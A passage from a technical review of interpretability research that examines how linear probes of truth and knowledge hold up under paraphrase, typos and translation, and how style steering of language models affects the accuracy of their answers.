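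Results for paraphrases vary widely, partly because researchers define "paraphrase" differently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.926 for a correctness probe on paraphrased answers to unseen questions, about 7% lower than with the original wording. This is a mild test, because each paraphrase only added a phrase such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before the same answer.

At the other extreme, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied an "honesty direction" in five model architectures and found that its AUC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased, held-out questions. The paraphrasing may not have caused the drop. If it had, heavier rewording should have lowered the AUC further, but replacing a few words lowered it about as much as rebuilding the sentence or translating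 it into another language and back (0.587, 0.593 and 0.579 respectively in Llama 3.1 8B). The direction probably didn't generalise to new questions, even without rewording.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that probes transfer well in some cases and poorly in others because a model has several truth directions, some that work for many kinds of statement and others that work for only one. The angle between the probes fitted in two domains, adjusted for how much the hidden states vary in each direction, accounted for almost all of the variation in how well a probe transferred between them (R² = 0.98). Transfer failed mainly when the reason a statement was false changed, for example to flattery of the user, and the study provides less evidence about changes of wording.

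### Retraining the probe on altered text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of separability in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered statements in ways meant to preserve the facts, then trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so a poor score could no longer come from using a probe on a kind of text it wasn't trained on.

They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Besides True-False, they used three sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA). They joined each question to one of its candidate answers, so that each item was either right or wrong.

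The alterations were:

- typos, with one to five characters changed, added or removed
- stray punctuation, inserted as often as every five characters
- "Yoda speak", which rearranges a sentence into something like "In Africa, Kenya is"
- negation, which reverses whether the statement is true
- machine translation into French and Spanish

Haller and colleagues used a linear probe, a nonlinear probe like Azaria and Mitchell's, and P(True), a test of the model's own judgement. For P(True), they showed the model six examples, asked whether a statement was (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and compared the probabilities of the two letters.

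They also needed to measure how unfamiliar each altered text was. Their choice was *perplexity*, which for a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N is

PPL = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) ]

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For OLMo, whose training data is public, Haller and colleagues compared perplexity with how often six-token sequences appear in that data. Versions of the True-False set with more common sequences had lower perplexity (correlation −0.69).

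On the original True-False statements, all three methods gave an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The nonlinear probe reached 0.94 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter one, but only 0.59 for the smallest, whose states were poorly separated from the start. As the text became less familiar, AUC fell on all four data sets for Llama 3.1 8B and in most of the other models. Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow representations of knowledge that depend on how closely a statement resembles the training data.

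The paper summarises each decline as the slope of a line relating AUC to perplexity. On True-False, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was about −0.45 with either probe and −0.64 with P(True). The paper calls these slopes standardised, but they can't all be fully standardised, because a fully standardised slope with a single predictor can't be below −1 and the slope for the 70-billion-parameter Llama was −5.30 on MMLU. The slopes are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how much separability any one model lost.

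The results vary more between models than the conclusion suggests. With the nonlinear probe, Gemma-3 4B had a slope of −0.07 on True-False, with a standard error of 0.07, so it showed no clear decline. With the linear probe, its slope was zero to two decimal places on every data set. This could mean that Gemma's representations are robust, but a probe that did equally badly on every version would give the same slope. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama model from their comparison of sizes for this reason.

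The largest Llama model is puzzling in the opposite way. Its slope on True-False was −1.53 with the nonlinear probe, the steepest of all, but only −0.37 with P(True), gentler than the 8-billion-parameter model's −0.64. If the large model had lost the distinction between true and false, its P(True) slope should have been steep as well. The probe may have been reading the wrong layers. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth from last and the last, which skips most of the upper half of an 80-layer network. They also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, where a different layer might have been best.

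### Could the model have failed to parse the text?

An obvious objection to Haller and colleagues is that typos make a fact harder to recognise, which prevented the model from looking up what it knew. If so, the experiment shows little about how the model represents that knowledge.

A typo can change the fact a sentence states. One wrong letter turns "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", and a probe that still labelled the sentence true would be wrong. Random edits rarely do this, but each time they do, they lower the best score that any reader of the text could achieve.

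Garg calls the best achievable score the *ceiling*, and measures a probe by how far it gets from floor to ceiling:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, a task simple enough that the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the data became noisier, the probe's R² (the share of variance explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U was (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before the change and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it. The model was still extracting about the same share of the information available in the data, so the lower R² was not evidence of a worse internal representation.

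The same thing could have happened with typos and stray punctuation. Without a ceiling for the damaged statements, such as how well people can judge them, nobody can say how much of the fall in AUC is due to the text itself. The results by topic strengthen this concern. Questions on high-school world history, which include long passages, had a slope of −2.04, compared with −0.57 for sociology, whose items are less than a tenth as long. In a long passage, stray punctuation has many more chances to interfere before the model reaches the final token, where the probe reads the state.

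Haller and colleagues checked MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. Separability fell about as quickly on those as on the full set, so the decline didn't come only from facts the model never knew. The parsing objection remains, because the model gave its correct answers to the undamaged questions.

The drop in AUC under translation is harder to dismiss, because a French sentence isn't damaged text. The translations didn't measurably raise perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B, yet they reduced AUC more than their perplexity would predict. Translation errors or the fixed choice of layer could account for some of the drop, but it is still the study's strongest evidence against a fact representation that is the same in every language.

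On negated statements, by contrast, retrained probes reached as high an AUC as on the originals. The reversal in Vicidomini's experiment therefore happened because the probe failed to transfer, and the hidden states still separated true statements from false ones. P(True) did get worse on negated statements, so a model can judge statements less accurately when asked even though its states separate them.

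### Why a fact must appear in more than one form

The opposite mistake is to find a clean separation and attribute it to the wrong property. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in Qwen3-14B, using 250 questions each from LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction, which means choosing the best explanation for some observations. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe distinguished these three supposed kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

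The probe also identified the data set with 100% accuracy. This was inevitable because each kind of reasoning came from a single data set, so the two sets of labels were equivalent. To remove the effects of format, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each hidden state from its data set, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted this prediction from the hidden state and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

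The second probe could hardly have done better, whatever had caused the separation. Regression on the data-set label removes the average difference between data sets, so every class of leftover states r has a mean of almost exactly zero. Consider a logistic probe with all its weights set to zero, which guesses each class with probability 1/3. For classes of equal size, the gradient of its average loss with respect to the weights for class k is

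(1/3) · (mean of r over all examples − mean of r over class k) = 0

so no small change to the weights improves the fit. Because the loss of a logistic probe is convex, zero weights are the best ones available, and the probe can only guess. If Qwen had a neuron that switched on for every deduction and for nothing else, this procedure would have deleted its signal along with the format.

The paper's limitations section acknowledges that including the data-set label may remove genuine signal. It suggests removing only the number of options and the response length, but leaves that test for later work. The option-count result is also strange. Only αNLI has two options, so a classifier given only the number of options could identify all of αNLI, guess one of the other data sets for everything else, and be right 66.7% of the time. The reported accuracy was 33.3%, which is chance, but the paper treats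 it as a sign that option count partly separates the classes.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried steering the model from one kind of reasoning to another. The chosen direction corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, against 31.7% for random directions of the same size, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. With at most 15 questions, the test was too small to rule out a real effect. The study shows that the original 100% was poor evidence for distinct kinds of reasoning, but Qwen may still have them.

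No statistical adjustment could have rescued the design. Suppose the average state for the questions in data set k is

h̄(k) = m + a(k) + b(k)

where a(k) is the effect of the kind of reasoning and b(k) the effect of everything else about the data set. Adding any vector to a(k) and subtracting it from b(k) gives the same average state, so the data can't determine how to divide the sum. The Kenya experiment would have the same problem if every question about an African country asked for a noun and every question about an Asian country asked for an adjective.

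A crossed design solves this by varying the two independently, so that a researcher can measure their separate effects and any interaction between them.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a crossed design for medical facts. It expresses the same facts in four registers, which differ in vocabulary, syntax and the density of abbreviations. The probe trains on textbook prose alone, and the measure of interest for each other register r is

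Δ(r) = AUC on unseen facts in textbook prose − AUC on unseen facts in register r

A gap of zero would mean register made no difference. Both tests use facts the probe has never seen, so difficulty with new facts isn't counted as difficulty with a new style. Such a comparison would have made the paraphrase results for the honesty direction far easier to interpret.

### What is left after removing the shared shift

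Retraining a probe shows whether altered states are still separable, but not how far they have moved. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this movement directly in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* Their benchmark has 4,411 items, of which 2,592 are facts from 21 relations and the rest are mathematics problems. A typical fact is that the writer Aagje Deken's native language was Dutch. Each item appears as an ordinary question and in variants that change the wording, format, context or language, which makes 76,766 queries.

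For each query, Shi and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, just before the model begins its answer. They used a fitted linear map to bring states from different layers into a common space and averaged the states for each fact within each kind of variant. The main comparison covers 16 models from the Qwen, OLMo, Gemma and Llama families.

Asking in another language might move the states for all facts in much the same way. Shi and colleagues wanted to discount such movement, so for each kind of variant they fitted a transformation

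A(v) = sRv + b

that brings the altered states as close as possible to the ordinary ones. The number s stretches or shrinks the whole set of states, R rotates or reflects it, and b shifts it. They fitted the transformation on other facts, so it couldn't adapt itself to the one under test. The leftover shift for a fact is then

d = (distance between its corrected state and its ordinary state) / (typical distance between two facts of the same relation)

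If d = 1, the change of question has moved Aagje Deken's state, even after correction, as far as the usual distance between two people in the native-language questions. *Latent state stability*, or LSS, turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

LSS = 1 / (1 + d)

The full calculation takes the median over the kinds of variant and then averages d over the last quarter of the layers.

The shared transformation accounted for between 93.2% and 95.8% of the squared movement. Changing the question therefore moves the states for different facts largely through one common transformation. This result is weaker than additivity, which would require every state to move by the same vector. A rotation, for example, preserves the distances between states but moves them in different directions, so it would still leave an interaction between fact and form.

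What remains is small compared with the original movement but not compared with the distances between facts. The scores below are for factual questions, with the leftover shift recovered as 1/LSS − 1:

| Model | Accuracy | LSS | Leftover shift, in typical distances between facts | KTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.599 | 0.302 | 2.31 | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.814 | 0.407 | 1.46 | 0.848 |
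| OLMo-2 13B | 0.865 | 0.562 | 0.78 | 0.904 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.71 | 0.892 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.785 | 0.638 | 0.57 | 0.923 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the average fact ends up away from its ordinary position by almost one and a half times the typical distance between facts of the same relation. In Llama3-70B, the most stable of the 16 models on facts, the leftover shift is a little over half the typical distance. These figures underestimate the mean shift because the published LSS averages the scores of individual facts. For example, two facts with d = 0 and d = 2 have LSS scores of 1 and 0.33. The average score of 0.67 converts to a shift of 0.5, although the mean shift is 1.

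The last column is *knowledge topology stability*, or KTS, which compares distances between facts instead of the positions of single facts. For each of two ways of asking, Shi and colleagues list the distances between every pair of facts in a relation, then compute the rank correlation between the two lists. A KTS of 1 means the order from the closest pair to the most distant is identical. The order is well preserved in Qwen2.5-7B (0.848) and Llama3-70B (0.923), even where individual facts move a long way.

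The simplest way for both to be true is for the facts of one relation to move together. If all the native-language facts shift by 1.46 typical distances in one direction, the distances among them don't change. Shi and colleagues fit one transformation for all 21 relations, so it may not remove some movement specific to a single relation. LSS counts that movement as instability, while KTS removes it by first subtracting the relation's average.

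Independent movements can also preserve the order of distances between facts. Suppose every fact moves 1.46 units in its own random direction. In a high-dimensional space, these movements are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the original differences between facts, so each squared distance grows by about 2 × 1.46² = 4.26. Two facts that were 0.8 units apart end up about 2.21 apart, and two that were 1.2 apart end up about 2.39 apart, so the closer pair is still closer. Each fact also remains identifiable, because it lies 1.46 units from its own old position and roughly √(1.46² + 1²) = 1.77 from the old position of a typical other fact.

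A high KTS may partly reflect shared answers. Many people in the native-language questions have the same native language, and the states just before the answer could be similar for everyone whose answer is "French". Pairs of these people would then be close together in every variant, even if the model didn't represent the individual people consistently.

Shi and colleagues tested whether changing a fact affects their scores more than changing its wording. Replacing the fact with another from the same relation changed LSS by 0.44 to 0.47 in three models, while variants that preserved the fact changed it by 0.12 to 0.27. The corresponding changes in KTS were 0.25 to 0.32 and 0.03 to 0.11. Content therefore affected both scores more than wording did, though wording still had a noticeable effect. The size of the shift depends on the common space. When the researchers used the raw hidden states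 instead, the ranking of models by LSS had a correlation of 0.47 with the original ranking. For KTS the correlation was 0.89, so the preserved ordering is the more secure finding.

A Qwen 7B model was also more likely to answer correctly about more stable facts when questions were asked in new ways. Among questions it had answered correctly in their ordinary form, its accuracy on a type of variant not used to compute the scores was 83.8% for facts with high LSS and 66.3% for facts with low LSS. Much of that information was already available from the model's output. A predictor of failure based on output features had an AUC of 0.7150, which rose only to 0.7169 with LSS added and to 0.7333 with both LSS and KTS added.

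Finally, Shi and colleagues used activation patching to check that the late states affect the answer. They took the last-token state from the ordinary question and copied it into a run on one of the variants. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from a different fact of the same relation. Around the middle of the network, the two rates were almost equal, at 38% and 36%. The late state therefore contains information specific to the fact, and the model uses it. However, patching a whole state also copies information about form along with the fact.

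## Steering style and what it does to truthfulness

Steering allows a more selective test than patching a whole hidden state. If a model represents style and knowledge separately, adding a style direction to its hidden states should change how an answer sounds without making it less accurate. Researchers have found directions for many styles, but fewer have checked whether steering with them affects accuracy. Those checks have usually found some loss of accuracy.

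### How to make a style direction

Like most steering directions, a style direction is usually a difference between average states. The researcher takes N pairs of texts that have the same content in different styles, such as a plain answer about Kenya and the same answer in mock Shakespeare, and compares the states at the same point in each, often the last token. At layer ℓ the direction is

v(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ [h(ℓ, styled text i) − h(ℓ, plain text i)]

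Each difference contains the change of style plus anything else that differs between the two texts. Averaging over N pairs shrinks the random differences roughly in proportion to 1/√N, but it doesn't shrink the systematic ones. If the Shakespearean answers are also vaguer than the plain ones, v will contain vagueness as well as Shakespearean style, however many pairs there are. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) call this "content pollution" in *Causal-Steer*.

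A common shortcut is to pair prompts instead of answers, using the same request with and without an instruction such as "be pessimistic". But one prompt in each pair then contains an extra instruction, so the steering vector v may partly represent the presence of any instruction.

The researcher then chooses a layer by trying the candidate directions on separate prompts. Strength is a compromise, because a weak push has no visible effect and a very strong one produces repetition or nonsense. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, set it separately for each state when they steered format. Let u be v rescaled to length one, and let z̄ be the average of h · u over prompts that contain the instruction. They add cu to the state, with

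c = z̄ − h · u

This moves the state along u to where it would typically be if the prompt had contained the instruction, so a state already there doesn't move.

Some directions steer much better than others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the average difference and steering success across 50 behaviours. But according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the differences within individual pairs point in similar directions. We would expect poor agreement among these differences if style and content interact, since the step from plain to Shakespearean would then depend on what the answer is about.

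### Format and length

Stolfo and colleagues made steering directions for formats such as JSON and all-lowercase text, for 19 languages and for brevity. They tested four models from the Phi-3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. When the prompt didn't mention the required format, the models met the requirement about 10% of the time by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt did include the instruction, compliance without steering was between 60% and 90%, and steering noticeably improved it in two of the four models.

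To see what the directions contained, the researchers scored each one against the vocabulary, as if it were a final hidden state. The JSON direction gave high scores to an opening brace and the word "json", and the German direction to common function words such as "die" and "im". But the top tokens for Urdu included "Islam" and "Pakistan", and those for Hindi included "India", so these two directions contained information about topic as well as language, when they should have changed only the language.

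Similarly, adding a direction made from the instruction to avoid a word made the model more likely to use it, because the direction represented the word but not the negation. Stolfo and colleagues got the intended effect by making a direction for including the word and subtracting it.

Steering for brevity had a more gradual effect. As the steering strength increased from 0 to 40, the summary of a film plot shrank from 324 words to 23. The hero also changed, from an artist called Alex to Leo, then Elara, then Lila. This hardly matters in fiction, but it shows that steering for length can also change the content.

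GPT-4o scored the quality of the answers with five yes/no questions about each request. Steering lowered the scores slightly, about as much as adding the instruction to the prompt did, so some of the drop probably comes from the format itself. The questions covered completeness and relevance, so an answer with a wrong date could still have scored well.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, measured correctness on school mathematics problems with a required answer format. They compared their own steering method, DIRECTER, with the earlier methods PASTA and SpotLight. These methods increase the model's attention to the instruction instead of adding a direction to its activations.

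| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| SpotLight | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |

DIRECTER compares the steered and unsteered predictions at every token. It keeps the steered choice only if the unsteered model also gives that token a reasonably high probability, and otherwise steers fewer layers and tries again. It got the format right as often as SpotLight did and produced more than twice as many correct answers. Since the model could use the format and still get the sums right, the earlier methods' losses came from how they enforced it.

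### Happy, poetic and simple answers

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, looked for a single direction for each of eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic, rap, Chinese and French. They used 10,000 instructions, each with and without a system prompt describing the style (a system prompt is a standing instruction at the start of a conversation). GPT-4 then picked the layer whose direction worked best.

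Instead of adding the direction during each run, they built it into the weights. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and r is the style direction with length one, the edited matrix is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

The edit multiplies the matrix's output along r by 1 + α and leaves its output in every direction perpendicular to r unchanged. It therefore amplifies a style signal that the model already produces.

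GPT-4 judged 95% of responses from the edited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to be in the right style. Xu and Sheng report 99% for system prompts, although they claim that the edit gives better adherence. Average quality out of 10 fell from 7.89 to 7.13 with the edit, and to 7.62 with a system prompt.

The best edit strengths were between 1.1 and 1.4, and a weaker edit did more harm. At α = 1.0, quality was only 5.23, with 45% of responses in the right style. GPT-4 was told to consider style as well as accuracy in its ratings, which could explain part of the drop but not all of it, because the unedited model scored 7.89 with no responses in the style.

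The edit had little effect on general knowledge. Scores on MMLU fell by 0.49 points in Llama and 0.68 in a Qwen model. Scores fell more on TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people to give popular but false answers. Llama dropped from 59.05 to 55.64 and Qwen from 60.17 to 56.81. Xu and Sheng suspect that the edit makes a model more likely to state unverified claims confidently. They don't say which style they used for this test, and a cheerful style might well increase confidence more than a switch to French would.

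They also found that a style edit couldn't give the model expertise. When they used one to create "a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids", the model didn't show the specialist knowledge that it showed when a prompt described the same character.

Wang and colleagues aimed for continuous control, so that a user could make an answer slightly or much more technical. To avoid content pollution, they trained a small add-on to the model's weights on texts in one style, then ran identical text through the model with and without the add-on, so that differences in the text couldn't affect the comparison. They added the direction given by the difference between the two runs at layers 18 to 23 of a Qwen model, and GPT-4.1 rated answers to 100 general-interest questions from 1 to 10.

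| Model and direction | Difficulty | Relevance | Fluency | Scientific accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, complex | 8.42 | 9.75 | 8.35 | 8.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, simple | 2.77 | 9.29 | 8.41 | 6.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, complex | 7.22 | 9.53 | 8.34 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1.92 | 6.88 | 6.58 | 4.06 |

The published comparison omits the unsteered models. The closest substitute is a rival method that barely changed the answers' difficulty, with accuracy of 8.41 to 8.68 in Qwen and 6.66 to 6.92 in Llama. Compared with that method, steering towards complex answers did not lower accuracy, while steering towards simple ones lowered it by about 1.8 points in Qwen and 2.6 in Llama.

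Simplicity is partly a matter of content, however, because a simpler explanation usually leaves something out, and the model may replace it with something false. When asked whether electric and magnetic fields affect space and time, the model steered towards simplicity wrote that a charge at rest has no direct effect on spacetime that would change how people measure distance and time. Later in the same answer, it wrote that electromagnetic energy does curve spacetime. General relativity supports the later claim. Steering towards formality would have been a cleaner test, but in that experiment Wang and colleagues rated only relevance, fluency, tone and formality, not accuracy.

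### StyliTruth

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, studied the loss of truthfulness directly and proposed a method called StyliTruth to prevent it. They steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat towards Shakespearean English and towards the Chinese of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, using about 4,000 pairs of plain and styled answers for each style. For truthfulness, they used 2,312 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, plus a Chinese translation.

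StyliTruth edits the outputs of individual attention heads. Shen and colleagues trained two linear probes on every head, one to distinguish styled from plain answers and one to distinguish true from false ones. They selected the heads whose probes were most accurate on each task, and some heads were selected for both. If a head was selected for only one task, StyliTruth steers it only toward the corresponding property, style or truthfulness.

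For a head on both lists, let the rows of ΔAₛ be its styled-minus-plain differences, and let the rows of ΔAₜ be its true-minus-false differences. Singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of a set of vectors, gives K main style directions, the columns of Vₛ. StyliTruth removes these from the truth differences:

ΔAₜ′ = ΔAₜ (I − Vₛ Vₛᵀ)

A second decomposition gives truth directions orthogonal to all K style directions. During generation, StyliTruth shifts the model's current state in both subspaces. The size of each shift depends on how far that state is from the average styled or truthful state, so it varies from token to token.

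A language model judged whether each answer was both truthful and informative, without considering style. CAA, ITI, DRESS and LM Steer are earlier steering methods. CAA adds a mean difference, as in the recipe above.

| Method | Novel: in the style | Novel: truthful and informative | Shakespeare: in the style | Shakespeare: truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Steer | 7.5% | 59.7% | 38.8% | 23.6% |
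| CAA | 96.3% | 29.2% | 81.3% | 13.9% |
| ITI | 97.5% | 9.7% | 98.8% | 19.4% |
| DRESS | 98.8% | 30.6% | 97.5% | 33.3% |
| StyliTruth | 91.3% | 50.0% | 97.5% | 38.9% |

This comparison also omits the unedited model, so the size of the original drop in truthfulness is uncertain. In Chinese, LM Steer hardly changed the style, so its 59.7% is probably close to the unedited model's score. CAA and DRESS roughly halved that figure, and StyliTruth recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The Shakespeare results have no similar baseline, because LM Steer produced the style in only 38.8% of answers but was still less truthful than DRESS and StyliTruth.

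The test was also small. Every truth score is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests 72 questions. If so, StyliTruth beat DRESS by 14 questions in Chinese (36 to 22) and by only four in English (28 to 24). StyliTruth also had an advantage because its truth directions came from TruthfulQA, the benchmark used for scoring, while the other methods had been fitted only to style.

Removing the orthogonalisation step, which separates the subspaces, lowered the Chinese truth score from 50.0% to 31.9%. Removing the token-by-token adjustment of strength lowered it at least as much. The paper reports 20.2% for that case, but this is probably a typo, because the combined style-and-truth score on the same row implies 29.2%, or 21 of 72 questions. Adjusting the strength seems to have helped about as much as separating the subspaces.

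The sample answers make it harder to tell what the truth score measures. Asked which birds can add as well as humans, the model steered with DRESS began "N neth erst been documented". Shen and colleagues present this as an untruthful claim that such birds exist. The opening looks more like a garbled "never been documented", and the full answer ends by denying that birds match human precision. One of StyliTruth's own showcase answers repeats the myth that medieval scholars generally thought the Earth was flat.

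### What the angles between style and truth show

Shen and colleagues attribute the loss of truthfulness to heads in which the style and truth directions overlap. They first compared the style direction in one head with the truth direction in another and found cosines near zero. These cosines are nearly uninformative because each head's output has its own coordinates. Rotating one head's coordinates and adjusting the weights on either side to match doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it can change the cosine with a direction in another head to any value. A fair comparison would require first mapping both directions into the residual stream.

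The comparison within heads is more informative, since rotating a head's coordinates doesn't change the angle between its two directions. The absolute cosine between the style and truth directions was larger in heads on both lists than in other heads. The difference in averages was moderate, at about 0.7 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.717). If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random head on both lists has a larger cosine than a random head from the other group about 69% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.0011 doesn't match the reported t of 2.7052, which gives a p-value of at least 0.003 even in a one-sided test with unlimited data. The difference may still be statistically significant.

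Noise could also have produced this result. Shen and colleagues chose the overlapping heads because probes could read both properties from them, so the mean differences in those heads are probably well estimated. In a head that barely responds to truth, the estimated truth direction is mostly noise, which moves its cosine with any other direction towards chance level. The absolute value of the cosine also hides its sign, and only a negative cosine would explain a loss of truthfulness. A positive cosine would mean that steering towards Shakespeare also steers towards truth.

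A subtler limitation of the orthogonalisation step is that it changes the truth directions but not the style push. Suppose the style direction in a head is (1, 0) and the truth direction is (−0.6, 0.8). A style push of one unit lowers the truth reading by 0.6. Removing style from the truth direction and rescaling gives (0, 1), but the style push still lowers the reading along the original truth direction by 0.6. An extra push towards truth is needed to restore it. Adding 0.75 units along (0, 1) does this without weakening the style, whereas adding 0.6 units along the original truth direction would also undo 36% of the style push.

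Shen and colleagues report that styled and plain answers largely overlap in the new truth subspace, and take this as evidence that the method separates style from truth. But the projection deletes the directions in which styled and plain answers differ most, so the overlap follows almost automatically. It doesn't show that the model's later layers get information about truth only from what remains. They also argue that the projection loses little information, estimating the loss as K/d, where d is the size of the head's output. This estimate assumes that the truth differences have no special alignment with the style directions. If that were true of the overlapping heads, there would be little reason to separate style from truth.

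### Shared directions or too strong a push

Style steering could reduce truthfulness because style and truth share directions, or because any large push disrupts the model. Varying the strength is one way to tell. For a small push of strength α along v, a truthfulness score changes approximately as

score(α) ≈ score(0) + α (g · v) + ½ α² (vᵀ H v)

where g is the direction in which the score rises fastest and H describes how the score curves. If style and truth share directions, g · v isn't zero. Even a gentle push then costs some truthfulness, and pushing the opposite way should increase it. General damage belongs to the squared term, which is tiny for small pushes and the same in both directions.

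Wang and colleagues varied the steering strength in both directions and found that relevance and fluency declined only at the extremes. Their accuracy ratings for Qwen suggest two effects, one that depends on the direction of steering and one that both directions share. Qwen scored 8.59 when steered towards complexity and 6.85 when steered towards simplicity. Half the gap, 0.87 points, is the effect that changes sign with direction. The average, 7.72, is about 0.8 points below the roughly 8.5 of the rival method that barely steered, and this drop is the shared effect. Both estimates are rough, because they assume equally strong steering each way and because complexity is partly a matter of content. In Llama, steering towards simplicity lowered relevance and fluency along with accuracy, which looks more like general damage.

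Shen and colleagues also varied the strength of their style and truth pushes. Pushing too strongly towards truth eventually lowered the combined score, as did editing more heads, which suggests that the amount of intervention matters. But Xu and Sheng's results are evidence against general damage as the explanation, since damage that lowered TruthfulQA by more than three points should presumably have lowered MMLU by more than half a point.

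Random directions of equal size would be another obvious control, but Shen and colleagues compared StyliTruth only with other steering methods, and Xu and Sheng compared their edit with system prompts and further training. Even a random control could mislead, because a model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) identified the 15 most sensitive directions in each of several settings, for behaviours such as sentiment and flattery. Typically, only 1% to 5% of a steering vector's squared length lay along these directions, but that part caused a disproportionate share of the change in output. Removing it improved the generated text in all 25 conditions they tested.

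A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average only 15/4,096, or 0.37%, of its squared length in any 15 chosen directions. A typical steering vector therefore has roughly 3 to 14 times that share in those directions. Such a vector could do more damage than a random vector of the same length even if it were unrelated to truth.

A style direction can also disturb features other than truth. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) measured how far steering moves a state along directions it wasn't meant to change. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on each of six benchmarks was lower when these unintended movements were larger (correlations stronger than −0.9). This damage depends on the direction of the push as well as its size, and it can occur even when style and truth don't overlap.

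A neutral style would make a better control than a random vector. Researchers could build a direction from pairs of ordinary paraphrases, scale it until it changes the next-token probabilities as much as the Shakespeare direction does, and compare the two on TruthfulQA. None of these style experiments includes that comparison. If both directions reduced truthfulness equally, the drop could be explained without any special connection between the Shakespeare direction and truth. Researchers could also prompt the unsteered model to answer like Shakespeare. If its answers became just as inaccurate, the cause would be the style itself or the judge's difficulty reading it, not the intervention on the hidden states.

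## The same fact as a noun, an adjective, a code word or in another language

Style steering changes the form of an answer, and researchers then measure whether the facts stay the same. The reverse experiment changes the fact and keeps the form. If a model represents content separately from its expression, a change to the hidden state that turns "Africa" into "Asia" should also turn "African" into "Asian", and it should work even when the model has to answer in a made-up code. This may fail, as in the constructed example with three coordinates, where the Africa-to-Asia step measured on nouns moved the adjective in the wrong direction. Wei and colleagues tried the experiment on real models.

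### A change of continent fitted on nouns

The experiments used instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Each prompt lists two countries from different continents, such as Kenya and then China, and the model must give the continent of either the first or the second. Changing "first" to "second" in this example changes the right answer from Africa to Asia. The prompt also specifies whether to answer with the continent's name, its adjective or a code word. For code words, it includes a key, such as "dax" for Africa, "wug" for Asia and "blicket" for Europe. The key doesn't show which continent each country is in, so the model still has to recall that.

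The main data set has only 24 countries, in four groups of six. Wei and colleagues used one group for fitting, one for screening layers and two for validation. The six countries in a group make three pairs, and asking about both countries in each pair gives six questions per form. Each continent is the answer once for the first country in a pair and once for the second, so averaging over a continent's questions cancels the effect of position.

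For each form, they recorded the last-position states of the six fitting questions and computed

μ = average of all six states

μ(k) = average of the two states whose answer is continent k

The three differences μ(k) − μ sum to zero, so they all lie in one plane. This plane is the *content space*. Deletion works as it does for a single direction, with P projecting a vector onto the plane:

h′ = h − P(h − μ)

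Wei and colleagues fitted a separate plane for each model, layer and form. As in their other experiments, they counted only the damage beyond what random changes caused. The table lists the layers where deletion did this extra damage in the screening group and both validation groups.

| Model | Nouns | Adjectives | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (36 layers) | 27–36 | 27–36 | 27–36 |
| Llama (28 layers) | 14–28 | 13–28 | 14–28 |
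| Gemma (34 layers) | 18–34 | 18–34 | 17–34 |

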